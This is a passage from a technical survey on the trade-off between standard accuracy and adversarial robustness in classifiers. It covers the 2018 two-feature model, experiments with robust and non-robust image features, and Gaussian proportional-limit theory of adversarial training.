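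The 2018 distribution is not r-separated for any relevant r. Its weak features are normally distributed, so every combination of their values can occur in both classes, and the strong feature sometimes disagrees with the label. Yang and colleagues also point out that the theorem requires ε ≥ 2η, while the perturbations in typical image attacks are much smaller than the class separation they measured.

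But a sample from the 2018 distribution would pass the same test. In the example, two points from opposite classes differ by a normal variable with variance 2 in each of 10,000 weak features, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest of these differences. Among 50,000 points, the closest pair with different labels would typically be more than 4 apart, over 50 times the attack budget of 0.08. Yet by the theorem, no classifier for this distribution is both robust and very accurate. In high dimension, samples can be far apart even when the distributions they come from overlap almost completely in every feature.

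Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only samples, which does not prove that a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust on the whole distribution. Their theorem still limits the scope of the 2018 result, because any task whose classes are truly separated avoids the trade-off. However, the measured distances between images do not show that image classification is such a task.

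Even on a separated task, training has to find the robust classifier. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, an adversarially trained network had 99.8% standard and about 93% robust accuracy on its training images, but only 83.5% and 43.5% on test images. They therefore attribute much of the trade-off to poor generalisation.

### Too little data

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues show how robust training can reduce standard accuracy even when a perfect and robust predictor exists. They study linear regression without noise, using the shortest weight vector that fits the training data exactly.

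Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training point is (0, 0, 1). The shortest weight vector that fits this point is (0, 0, 1), which gets the first weight wrong. Adding the point (1, 1, 0) with its correct value, 1, changes the shortest fit to (½, ½, 1). This halves the error in the first weight, but the second weight, which was correct, is now wrong by ½. If the features have mean zero and are uncorrelated, adding this correct example raises the expected squared error whenever the second feature's variance is more than three times the first's. The problem disappears when there are enough points to determine all three weights.

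On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in standard error between adversarial and standard training shrank as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, had found that adversarial training helped standard accuracy on small training sets, particularly on MNIST, and hurt it on larger ones. The two findings may reflect different parts of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Min and colleagues (2020) in which, for weak attacks, the gap first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero. For strong attacks in the same model, a trade-off remains even with infinite data.

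If limited data causes the loss of standard accuracy, extra unlabelled data should reduce it. In robust self-training, a standard model labels a large set of new images, and a second model trains adversarially on both the old and new images. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this removes the trade-off for noiseless linear regression. On CIFAR-10, 500,000 unlabelled images raised the standard accuracy of adversarial training from 87.3% to 91.8% and its robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. A standard model that used the same extra images reached 96.4% standard accuracy, still nearly 5 points higher.

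The amount of data needed could be enormous. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) adapts the idea of a small feature that reveals the label. The other features in its model are random signs, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. A classifier can be perfectly accurate using only the small feature, and perfectly robust if it computes the function from the signs instead. But a learner must see nearly every combination of signs to learn that function. With 23 features, any learning method trained on 50,000 points has an average robust accuracy below 51%.

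These results concern tasks for which a robust and accurate predictor exists, so they do not contradict the 2018 theorem. They offer a different explanation for the accuracy losses seen on images, in which the trade-off would eventually vanish with more data. In some other tasks, as in the 2018 one, more data does not remove the trade-off. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that learn a classification task from examples in their input, and proves that adversarial training lowers their standard accuracy even with unlimited training tasks and examples.

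### Distance from the Bayes-optimal classifier

Two papers from late 2026 study how far the best robust classifier can be from the Bayes-optimal one when any classifier is allowed. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compare the regions that the two classifiers assign to a class. Within any bounded area, the regions differ by a distance of at most order ε if the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth and at most order √ε if it has corners. They contrast this with earlier results on simple classifiers and describe the 2018 theorem as being about linear classifiers, although it covers all classifiers.

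Their result does not contradict the theorem. It assumes that the data have continuous densities, which the two-valued strong feature lacks, and its constants typically grow with dimension. In the smooth case the bound is proportional to dε. The 2018 theorem concerns budgets ε of order 1/√d, for which dε grows like √d, while a typical point lies only about 4/√d from the averaging classifier's boundary. The bound therefore gives no information about the 2018 task in high dimension. Even when the distance between boundaries is small, the loss of accuracy can still be large. In the example, moving the averaging classifier's boundary by 0.04 in the ℓ∞ norm misclassifies half of one class.

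*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) measures error directly and does find a trade-off. Suppose the input is a single number and the more probable label switches back and forth over short intervals. A classifier that follows every switch is accurate, but each switch creates a strip of vulnerable points about as wide as the attack radius r. Ignoring an interval of width h removes its switches and, if the label probabilities change linearly, lowers standard accuracy by about h². For robustness it is therefore better to ignore intervals narrower than about √r, even when there is enough data to detect them.

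In one of their examples, with n training points and an attack radius of n^(−1/2), the best possible robust error exceeds the Bayes-optimal standard error by an amount of order n^(−3/8). For classifiers that keep the best possible rate for standard error, this excess is at best of order n^(−1/3). These are worst-case rates over a broad class of distributions, and they apply to every learning method, so a trade-off can arise without the special structure of the 2018 task. This trade-off is much milder, however. The two rates differ by a factor of n^(1/24), which is less than 2 for a million points if constants are ignored, and both excess errors vanish as n grows and the attack shrinks. In the 2018 model the attack also shrinks as d grows, but the weak features' means shrink at the same rate, so the loss of robust accuracy remains.

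## Tests on image data, 2018 to 2026

The 2018 theorems concern a synthetic distribution. They matter for real classifiers only if real data also contain features that predict the label but stop doing so under small perturbations. Researchers have looked for such features mainly in small images. They first studied the pixels that a linear classifier uses, and later built training sets in which only one kind of feature was meant to predict the label.

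### Which pixels a linear classifier uses

Tsipras and colleagues started with a task simple enough for a linear classifier, telling MNIST 5s from 7s. They trained one classifier normally and another adversarially, with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.2, and compared each pixel's weight with its correlation with the label (the absolute value of the average of y xⱼ). By the argument given earlier, adversarial training should give zero weight to every pixel whose correlation is below ε. If the two digits are equally common, these are the pixels whose average brightness differs by less than 0.4 between 5s and 7s.

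The weights matched the prediction. The standard classifier gave weight even to very weakly correlated pixels, while the adversarially trained one used no pixels whose correlation was below a threshold that depended on ε. The attack cut the standard classifier's test accuracy from 92.10% to 14.95%. The adversarially trained classifier's reported test accuracy was 70.05% without an attack and 74.65% under attack. At least one of these two figures must be wrong, because robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy. On the training images, the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy was 94.05% without an attack and 76.05% under attack.

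Tsipras and colleagues then ranked the pixels by their correlation with the label and trained classifiers on only the highest-ranked ones, without adversarial training. Past a certain point, adding more weakly correlated pixels raised standard accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. A classifier trained this way on only a few of the most correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one. The trade-off therefore came from the choice of features, not from adversarial training.

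This experiment matches the 2018 model more closely than any other on real data, but the task is easy and the classifier is linear. Some of the weak correlations may also be accidental. A pixel unrelated to the digit will correlate slightly with the label in any finite sample, just as heads and tails typically differ by about √N in N tosses of a fair coin. A standard classifier gives weight to these pixels, which makes it more fragile without making it more accurate.

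### The trade-off on CIFAR-10, then and now

A neural network's features are harder to inspect than pixels, so on CIFAR-10 Tsipras and colleagues measured only the trade-off between standard accuracy and robustness. Their normally trained network had a standard accuracy of 92.20%. The table compares it with networks of the same design that they trained adversarially at three ℓ∞ budgets.

| Attack budget ε | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, standard training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
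|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 0.99% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 0.08% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 0.00% | 41.93% |

Leaving half of each training batch unperturbed reduced the drop in standard accuracy caused by adversarial training but did not eliminate it. At ε = 8/255, standard accuracy rose to 84.72% and robust accuracy fell to 37.56%. The drop in standard accuracy was much smaller on MNIST. Adversarial training with ε = 0.1 gave a standard accuracy of 99.36%, compared with 99.31% for standard training, and even ε = 0.3 lowered it only to 97.37%. In the terms of the 2018 model, the strong features of MNIST are nearly sufficient for accurate classification by themselves.

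Later networks are far better on both measures. The benchmark tracker CodeSOTA lists a 2023 network by Peng and colleagues with 71.1% robust accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks that is harder to withstand than the projected gradient descent used in 2018. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that a larger network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first on RobustBench, the standard leaderboard, in mid-2026, so the best robust accuracy is now above 71%.

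*VanillaBench* (2026) compared adversarially trained networks with standard networks of the same or a similar architecture and found that adversarial training still substantially lowers standard accuracy. Its CIFAR-10 networks for the 8/255 budget had standard accuracies of 82% to 94% and robust accuracies of 27% to 64%. The highest of these standard accuracies is above that of the standard network of 2018, so the images alone did not determine the losses measured in 2018.

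These figures are weak evidence for the two-type model in particular. A network may lose standard accuracy under adversarial training because it stops using fragile features, but the cause may also be too little data or capacity, the rival explanations discussed in the previous section.

### Few and many training images

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet that merges similar classes into a few broad groups such as dogs and birds. They found that adversarial training helped standard accuracy on small training sets and hurt it on large ones.

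Tsipras et al. argue that a small training set does not contain enough information to learn a good standard classifier, so the extra constraint in adversarial training works like data augmentation. Adversarial training helps most on MNIST, possibly because a good digit classifier needs to ignore small pixel changes even without adversarial attacks.

The 2018 model produces the same reversal. The learners in the discussion of transfer ignore the strong feature and estimate the weights of the 10,000 weak features from their training points. With 50 training points, these weights are so noisy that the classifier is right only about 86% of the time, compared with 95% for a classifier that uses only the strong feature. The two are equally accurate at about 130 training points. With 1,000, the strong-feature classifier is nearly 5 percentage points less accurate.

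This agreement is somewhat stronger evidence for the two-type model than the CIFAR-10 table is, because the view that adversarial training is a form of data augmentation predicts that it does no harm at any sample size. However, the agreement does not distinguish the two-type model from other accounts in which adversarial training restricts what a network can learn, because such a restriction usually helps when data are scarce.

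### Robust and non-robust features in a network

To test for the features directly, researchers needed a definition that also covers neural networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues gave one in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For two classes, the usefulness defined earlier becomes the average of y f(x), and robust usefulness becomes the average of the lowest value of y f(x + δ) over all allowed perturbations δ. A feature is robust if both are positive, and useful but non-robust if its usefulness is clearly above zero and its robust usefulness is negative.

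An attacker can therefore make a non-robust feature indicate the wrong class on average. In a deep network, the relevant features are the activations of the second-to-last layer. The last layer combines them linearly, so the network is a linear classifier on learned features.

A feature can be non-robust without being weak. In the 2018 example, the pooled feature z, rescaled to variance 1 over both classes, has a usefulness of 0.97, higher than the strong feature's 0.9, yet an attack with ε = 0.08 reverses it. Experiments based on these definitions can show that images contain predictive, fragile features, but not that each one is a sum of many weak features. The evidence for that part of the 2018 model still comes mostly from the MNIST pixels.

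### Removing the non-robust features

If standard networks are fragile because of non-robust features, standard training on images without such features should give a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tried to build such images from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they recorded the activations in the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network. They started from a different, randomly chosen training image and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until it produced the same activations. They gave the new image the label of the image whose activations it matched.

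For a picture of a ship, the resulting image contains whatever the robust network uses to recognise ships. Everything the network does not use should still come from the random starting image and so carry no information about the label. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built a second dataset the same way from a standard network. The table gives accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, with attack budgets measured in the ℓ2 norm.

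| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, images from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, images from the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 from 4.49% to 48.20%. The control shows that the construction alone does not cause this improvement. The results also held for networks with a different architecture from the source network.

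The new network is still far less robust than the one used to construct its training images. In a variant of the dataset that started from random noise, robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 was 77.33% on the constructed training images, 62.49% on new images constructed in the same way and 48.27% on ordinary test images. Overfitting therefore lowered robust accuracy by about 15 points, and the difference between constructed and ordinary images lowered it by about another 14.

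Later tests were less favourable. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, applied AutoAttack to networks trained on such datasets. Robust accuracy was about 19% under the ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.5, close to the original 21.85%, but only about 12% under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 4/255. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured robust accuracy of 42.2% at ε = 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 83.2% and 61.6% for their adversarially trained network.

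Crawford and colleagues also found a likely reason. They repeated the construction, using the network trained on the "robust" images as the source. The resulting images looked much more like those from a standard network than those from an adversarially trained one, which suggests that the new network relied on non-robust features. The construction makes an image informative for one robust network, but another network can compute different, fragile features from the same pixels. The experiment therefore shows that the training images affect robustness, but it did not achieve the intended clean split between the two types of feature.

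### Learning from labels that look wrong

The other experiment in the paper by Ilyas and colleagues tests whether non-robust features are useful by themselves. They took each training image, chose a target class, and perturbed the image slightly (ℓ2 budget 0.5 on CIFAR-10) until a standard network assigned it to that class. Then they labeled the image with the target class, so a person might see an ordinary cat labeled "deer". Finally, they trained a new network on these images in the standard way and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

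In one version they chose the target classes at random. In the other they used a fixed rule that moved every class to the next, so that all cats became deer. The new networks reached the following accuracies on the normal test images:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
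| Perturbed images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine groups here. The CIFAR-10 networks also reached 55% with random targets and 44% with the fixed rule on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later.

The fixed rule gives the more convincing result. A network that learned from the visible content of its training images would label every normal cat a deer and get almost everything wrong. The actual network was right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in normal images. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, accuracy fell to 5.8%, and the new network gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% when the source network was a standard one.

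The two-type model predicts a stronger effect than the one measured on CIFAR-10. If we attack the points of the 2018 example with ε = 2η and then swap their labels, the weak features agree with the new labels and the strong feature usually contradicts them. The best classifier for this training set classifies about 99.99% of normal points correctly. The corresponding accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 43.7%, so either the perturbations transfer only part of the useful non-robust information, or the visible content of the images competes with it much more strongly than the single strong feature does in the model.

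The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper in August 2019, together with replies. One of them, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), identified a flaw in the version with random targets. Random labels are initially unrelated to the visible content, but perturbing an image towards "deer" can also very slightly strengthen its robust deer features. Goh trained a linear classifier on the perturbed images using only ten provably robust features, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on normal images. At least that much of the 63.3% could therefore come from robust features. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which matches the result on Restricted ImageNet.) With the fixed rule, the same test gave 6.81%, below chance, so Goh found no leakage and judged that result sound.

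Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network might just be copying the old one (distillation). Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network cannot be recovering the old one's weights. They argued that if it copies the old network's features, those features must be useful on normal images, which is their claim. The reply seems right, but it does not show that a network trained without the old one would rely on the same features to the same extent.

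In one of the supporting comments, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer trained networks on only the high-frequency part of images, fine detail that looks meaningless to people, and the networks could still classify. This shows, without any adversarial attack, that images contain predictive patterns that people do not use. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, remarked that even the initially sceptical groups eventually replicated and extended the findings. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 and obtained 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule.

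The definitions held up less well than the experiments. In another comment, Goh pointed out that adding a fragile, useless component to a robust, useful feature can produce one that counts as "useful, non-robust" under the definitions. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this, but replied that such mixtures cannot explain the fixed-rule result, because the attack would reverse only the useless component and the new network would learn to associate the useful one with the wrong class.

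### Adversarial examples that use no shared feature

The relabelling experiment shows that ordinary attacks change useful features, but not that all adversarial examples do. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built some that apparently do not. The attack pushed one network towards a target class while keeping ten others, trained on the same data from different random starting points, on the true class. It fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Against a newly trained network, it succeeded 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack.

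Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these perturbations. The new network gave 2.5% of normal images the correct label and 75.9% the shifted label, so it had learned only from the visible content. Even the ordinary ℓ∞ attack gave a weaker result than the original paper's ℓ2 attack, with 23.7% of images labelled correctly and 40.4% given the shifted label. How much a network relies on non-robust features therefore depends on the attack and the training set-up.

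A toy problem in the same comment has no fragile features. The images are all black or all white, with a little random noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand ℓ∞ attacks up to 0.9. But Nakkiran trained a neural network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including the wrong labels, and a perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data and became fragile by fitting the wrong labels.

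Engstrom and colleagues accepted that such "bugs" exist. They had claimed only that useful non-robust features exist and account for part of the vulnerability, so removing the bugs would not eliminate it. They observed that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer and that a new network learns nothing from them, which strengthens the link between transfer and useful features.

The dispute is then about proportions, which Crawford and colleagues tried to measure. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and compared the copies' average output on an image before and after an attack on the original network. They divided the change by the typical difference between normal images of the two classes involved. A value near 1 means that the attack changed the copies' output as much as a real change of class would. They treat a value near 0 as a sign of a bug.

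For a standard CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% of the successful attacks at ε = 1/255 had a value below 0.1. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, the usual budget. At that budget, nearly all successful attacks on a standard network therefore change features that other networks share, as the two-type model requires. For adversarially trained networks, the share at 8/255 was 36.6%, so non-robust features do not explain all of the vulnerability that remains after adversarial training.

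The measure relies on all copies of a network learning the same features. If each copy used a different subset of many weak features, an attack on one subset would look like a bug even though it changed a useful feature. But further evidence suggests that bugs are distinct from useful features. Crawford and colleagues applied the small random changes used in training, such as flips and crops, to attacked images. Ordinary attacks still produced the target class 95.1% of the time, while Nakkiran-style attacks did so only 3.9% of the time.

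Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low when the weights change slightly, cut the share of attacks below 0.1 at ε = 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. It did not make the shared features harder to change. Changing them took an average ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.013 with or without the method, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network.

Bugs do not strictly contradict the 2018 model. A classifier trained on few points has noisy weights, and an attacker who exploits only that noise can harm this classifier without harming another (see the discussion of transfer). But the model's two types of feature cannot account for fragility that comes from fitting wrong labels, as in Nakkiran's black and white images.

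### Features that help only one kind of training

Li and colleagues accept that non-robust features help a network trained on labels, but doubt that this makes them real features of the images, because a meaningless mark added to every picture of one class would also help. They propose that a truly useful feature should help under several training methods, and test three that learn from images without labels: contrastive learning, filling in hidden parts of an image, and removing added noise (the method behind diffusion models).

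They trained networks with each method on datasets built to contain only robust or only non-robust features, then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy of the same method on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods, including training on labels, was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs from 200 classes, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134.

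The comparison is uneven because Li and colleagues built the non-robust images by changing random starting images by at most 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, but set no limit on changes to the robust images. The visible content of a non-robust image therefore comes from its starting image and has nothing to do with its label. A method trained without labels is likely to learn that content rather than the faint signal added to it, so low accuracy is expected even if the signal is a useful feature.

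Their reverse test is harder to dismiss. They extracted non-robust features from a contrastive network, starting from random noise, and used them to train networks with the other methods. Contrastive learning reached 60.02% on CIFAR-10 with these features, but training on labels reached only 18.71%, even though the learner could see the labels in this test. Non-robust features therefore seem to depend on how the source network learned, whereas the weak features in the 2018 model belong to the data and are available to any learner. The earlier evidence still holds for a network trained on labels and attacked through its predictions, which is the case the 2018 model describes.

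### Biomedical images

Nearly all these results come from a few collections of everyday photographs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five medical tasks from the MedMNIST collection, whose images include tissue slides, X-rays and CT scans. They perturbed each image towards a random class by at most 4/255 in ℓ∞ norm, then trained a new network on the perturbed images. They report balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally.

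The new networks scored well above chance on all five tasks. They reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia in X-rays, where chance is 50%. Because the study used random targets, some of this accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh described. The study did not include a version with targets chosen by a fixed rule, which could have excluded this possibility.

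Mouton and colleagues also trained networks adversarially, which lowered accuracy on normal images by 2 to 12 points. Accuracy fell from 88.55% to 76.08% on tissue slides and from 82.90% to 72.60% on retinal scans. Under attack, the standard networks classified almost no images correctly, while the adversarially trained ones were 57% to 74% accurate. Tsipras and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10, which contains very different images.

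Mouton and colleagues then tested the same networks on images with ordinary defects such as blur, noise, altered contrast and compression. Adversarial training improved accuracy on every task except pneumonia, including from 24.89% to 45.78% on tissue slides and from 27.72% to 60.90% on retinal scans. The 2018 model does not predict this gain for random noise, because such noise largely cancels when a classifier averages many weak features. Blur and contrast changes alter many pixels together, as an attack does, and may reverse or erase weak features in a similar way. The images were only 32 pixels wide and the defects were artificial. The researchers also did not train any network on defective images, and doing so might have narrowed the gap.

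## Gaussian models and two-block covariances, 2019 to 2023

Between 2019 and 2023, theorists studied strong and weak features using Gaussian data, which let them calculate the errors while varying the features' variances, the attack norm and the number of training points. Some papers added an attacker to Gaussian data, while others had no attacker and divided the features into two blocks, one with large variance and one with small. The block feature model of 2024 combined the two approaches.

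### Two Gaussian classes and an attacker

Besides its image experiments, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* contains a theoretical analysis of a simple classification task. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and given y, the input x is normal with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ. The learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood and predicts the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ. If the features are independent given the label, each feature's weight is its entry in μ divided by its variance.

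This fit measures the distance between a point and its class mean in standard deviations (the Mahalanobis distance), but an ℓ2 budget limits ordinary Euclidean distance. Where the standard deviation is small, a short perturbation therefore covers many standard deviations. Ilyas and colleagues prove that the vulnerability in this task comes from the mismatch between the two distances. They replace the fixed budget with a penalty on the size of the perturbation, with constant C, and find that the attack raises the loss in proportion to

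Σᵢ (Cσᵢ² / (Cσᵢ² − 1))² − d,

where the σᵢ² are the variances along the data's principal directions. (Their theorem penalises the length of the perturbation, but the proof requires its square.) For a given total variance, this quantity is smallest when all the variances are equal. With C = 50 and variances of 1 and 0.04, it is almost 19 times as large as with two variances of 0.52.

By this measure, the weak features of the 2018 model are as robust as possible to an ℓ2 attack because they all have variance 1, even though they are fragile under ℓ∞ attacks.

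The theorem concerns likelihood, not classification errors. The attacker makes each point less likely under its class by pushing it further from the class mean, on whichever side it already lies. This increases the margin for half of the points.

### An example with two features

Suppose the first feature has mean 2y and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean 0.6y and standard deviation 0.2. The second is the better predictor, since its mean is three standard deviations from zero rather than two, but a much smaller perturbation can flip the sign of its mean. Standard fitting gives the features weights of 2/1 = 2 and 0.6/0.04 = 15.

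Robust fitting minimises the same loss on attacked data. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for small budgets, the learner still finds the correct mean but replaces each variance σ² with

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4),

where λ falls as the attack budget grows. With 1/λ = 0.24, the learned variances are 1.44 and 0.36, so the standard deviations rise from 1 and 0.2 to 1.2 and 0.6. The attack stretches each point's deviation from its class mean by a factor of 1.2 in the first feature and 3 in the second, and the learner fits the stretched data. The new weights are about 1.39 and 1.67.

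Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, give the accuracy of any linear classifier on such data. Its standard accuracy is Φ(w·μ/s) and its robust accuracy is Φ((w·μ − ε‖w‖∗)/s), where s = √(wᵀΣw) is the standard deviation of the score within a class. For the example, these formulas give the following accuracies:

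| ℓ2 attack budget ε | Standard fit | Robust fit | First feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.98% | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 93.4% | 97.0% | 93.3% |
| 1 | 27.7% | 87.0% | 84.1% |

The robust fit relies less on the fragile feature but still benefits from it. In the 2018 model, by contrast, adversarial training drops the weak features completely once ε exceeds their mean.

As the budget grows, the learned covariance approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, and the weight vector turns towards μ, the line joining the two class means. In the example, the angle between the weight vector and μ falls from 66° to 34°. Ilyas and colleagues use this to explain why, as Tsipras and colleagues observed, the gradients of robust models look more meaningful to people. For a linear classifier the gradient is the weight vector, so after robust fitting it points more directly from one class to the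 other.

### The proportional limit

These calculations assume that the learner knows the whole distribution. To study the effect of sample size, later papers use the proportional limit, in which the dimension d and the number of training points n both tend to infinity while the ratio α = n/d, called the sample complexity, stays fixed. A model with α below 1 has more weights than training points and is called overparameterised.

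If a classifier sets w to the average of yx over its n training points and every feature has variance 1, each weight equals the true mean plus noise with variance 1/n. When μ has length V = 2 and α = 1, the noise is about half the size of a typical mean in every dimension, so the learner never estimates the individual weights accurately.

The accuracy, however, depends only on w·μ and the length of w, and both settle down as d grows. The product w·μ tends to V². The squared length tends to V² + 1/α, because it includes d squared noise terms that average 1/n each. With 10,000 features, the sum of these noise terms typically varies by only about 1.4%. The standard accuracy therefore tends to

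Φ(V² / √(V² + 1/α)),

and an ℓ2 attack subtracts ε inside the brackets. With V = 2 and ε = 1, a classifier trained on one point for every four dimensions has a standard accuracy of 92.1% and a robust accuracy of 66.1%. At α = 1 the figures are 96.3% and 78.5%, and with unlimited data they are 97.7% and 84.1%.

In the proportional limit, the formula gives the actual error of such averaging classifiers, whereas earlier work had bounded it. An upper bound that falls as n grows is not enough to determine whether the error itself falls steadily, or which of two training methods is better.

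Adversarial training has no such simple formula for the weights, but the errors of the resulting classifier also depend on only a few numbers. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis, 2020) shows that three numbers determine these errors for a linear classifier on Gaussian data: the dual norm of the weight vector w, the size of its component along the true direction, and the size of the rest of w. The last two are measured after rescaling by the covariance.

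The papers find these numbers with the convex Gaussian min-max theorem. They first replace the inner maximum with its closed form and rewrite training as a min-max problem in which the random data matrix appears linearly. The theorem then lets them replace that matrix, which has n × d random entries, with two random vectors of lengths n and d. In the limit, the simpler problem has the same relevant properties and depends on the two vectors only through averages. This leaves an optimisation over five to nine scalars, which a computer can solve quickly.

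### Regression under attack

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) applies this method to regression. The features are independent with variance 1, the target is the score of a fixed weight vector (the teacher) plus noise, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget ε. Standard and adversarial risk, the mean squared errors without and with an attack, replace the two error rates. The worst attack adds ε‖w‖₂ to the size of every prediction error, so adversarial training minimises the average of (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₂)².

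With unlimited data, every optimal trade-off between the two risks is achieved by scaling down all the teacher's weights by the same factor. For example, when the signal and the noise are equally strong and ε = 0.5, minimising the adversarial risk roughly halves every weight. This lowers the adversarial risk from 2.05 to 1.76 and raises the standard risk from 1 to 1.23. More data cannot remove this trade-off, but it differs from the one in the 2018 model because the robust predictor uses the same features in the same proportions as the teacher. In classification, scaling down all the weights equally would not change any predictions.

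With finite data, adversarial training with a small or moderate budget lowers the standard risk as well when α is below 1. This benefit fades as α increases. At α = 10, the standard risk barely changes at small training budgets and rises at larger ones. As α tends to infinity, adversarial training with a suitable budget reaches the optimal trade-off curve.

Shrinkage may explain the benefit at small α, since it reduces the noise in poorly estimated weights. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) also links adversarial training to shrinkage. Tsipras and colleagues saw the same reversal on images. The reversal is not specific to their 2018 model, since it also occurs in the regression model, which does not distinguish strong features from weak ones.

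Javanmard and colleagues also found double descent, in which test error rises to a peak and then falls as the number of weights per training point increases. In ordinary least squares, the peak occurs at α = 1, where the model first has enough weights to fit the training data exactly. A larger training budget moves the peak to models with more weights per point.

### Classification under attack

The two classification papers cover more attack norms and covariances than the regression paper does.

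| Analysis | Task | Covariance | Attack norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javanmard and colleagues | Regression with a linear teacher | Identity | ℓ2 |
| Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi | Two Gaussian classes | Identity, or any in which μ is an eigenvector | Any ℓp with p ≥ 1 |
| Taheri and colleagues | Two Gaussian classes, or labels from a linear teacher | Positive definite, with variances bounded above and away from zero | Main results for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ |

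Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi prove that there is a sharp threshold in α below which the training data are robustly separable, meaning that some linear classifier labels every training point correctly even after the worst attack within the budget. Above the threshold, almost certainly no linear classifier does. The threshold falls as the attack budget grows.

For robustly separable data, ℓ2 adversarial training does not change standard accuracy. Gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest worst-case margin relative to the length of w. An ℓ2 attack reduces this margin by ε in every direction, so the best direction stays the same. An ℓ1 or ℓ∞ attack reduces it by ε‖w‖∗/‖w‖2, where ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm. This ratio depends on how the weight is spread over the features, so adversarial training with either budget changes the direction, and it lowers standard accuracy.

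Above the threshold, ℓ2 adversarial training raised standard accuracy at every α in the numerical examples. With ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets, standard accuracy first rose and then fell as the budget increased, and the turning point depended on α. These examples used features of equal variance. Simulations with 400 features closely matched the predictions, so the limit is useful in moderate dimensions.

In the equal-variance ℓ2 case, standard and robust accuracy are Φ(r) and Φ(r − ε), where r is w·μ divided by the length of w. Any change in the direction of w that improves one therefore improves the other. For this reason, with ample data, adversarial training gains nothing in a block feature model with a single block. A trade-off can appear only if the variance differs between directions or the attacker uses another norm.

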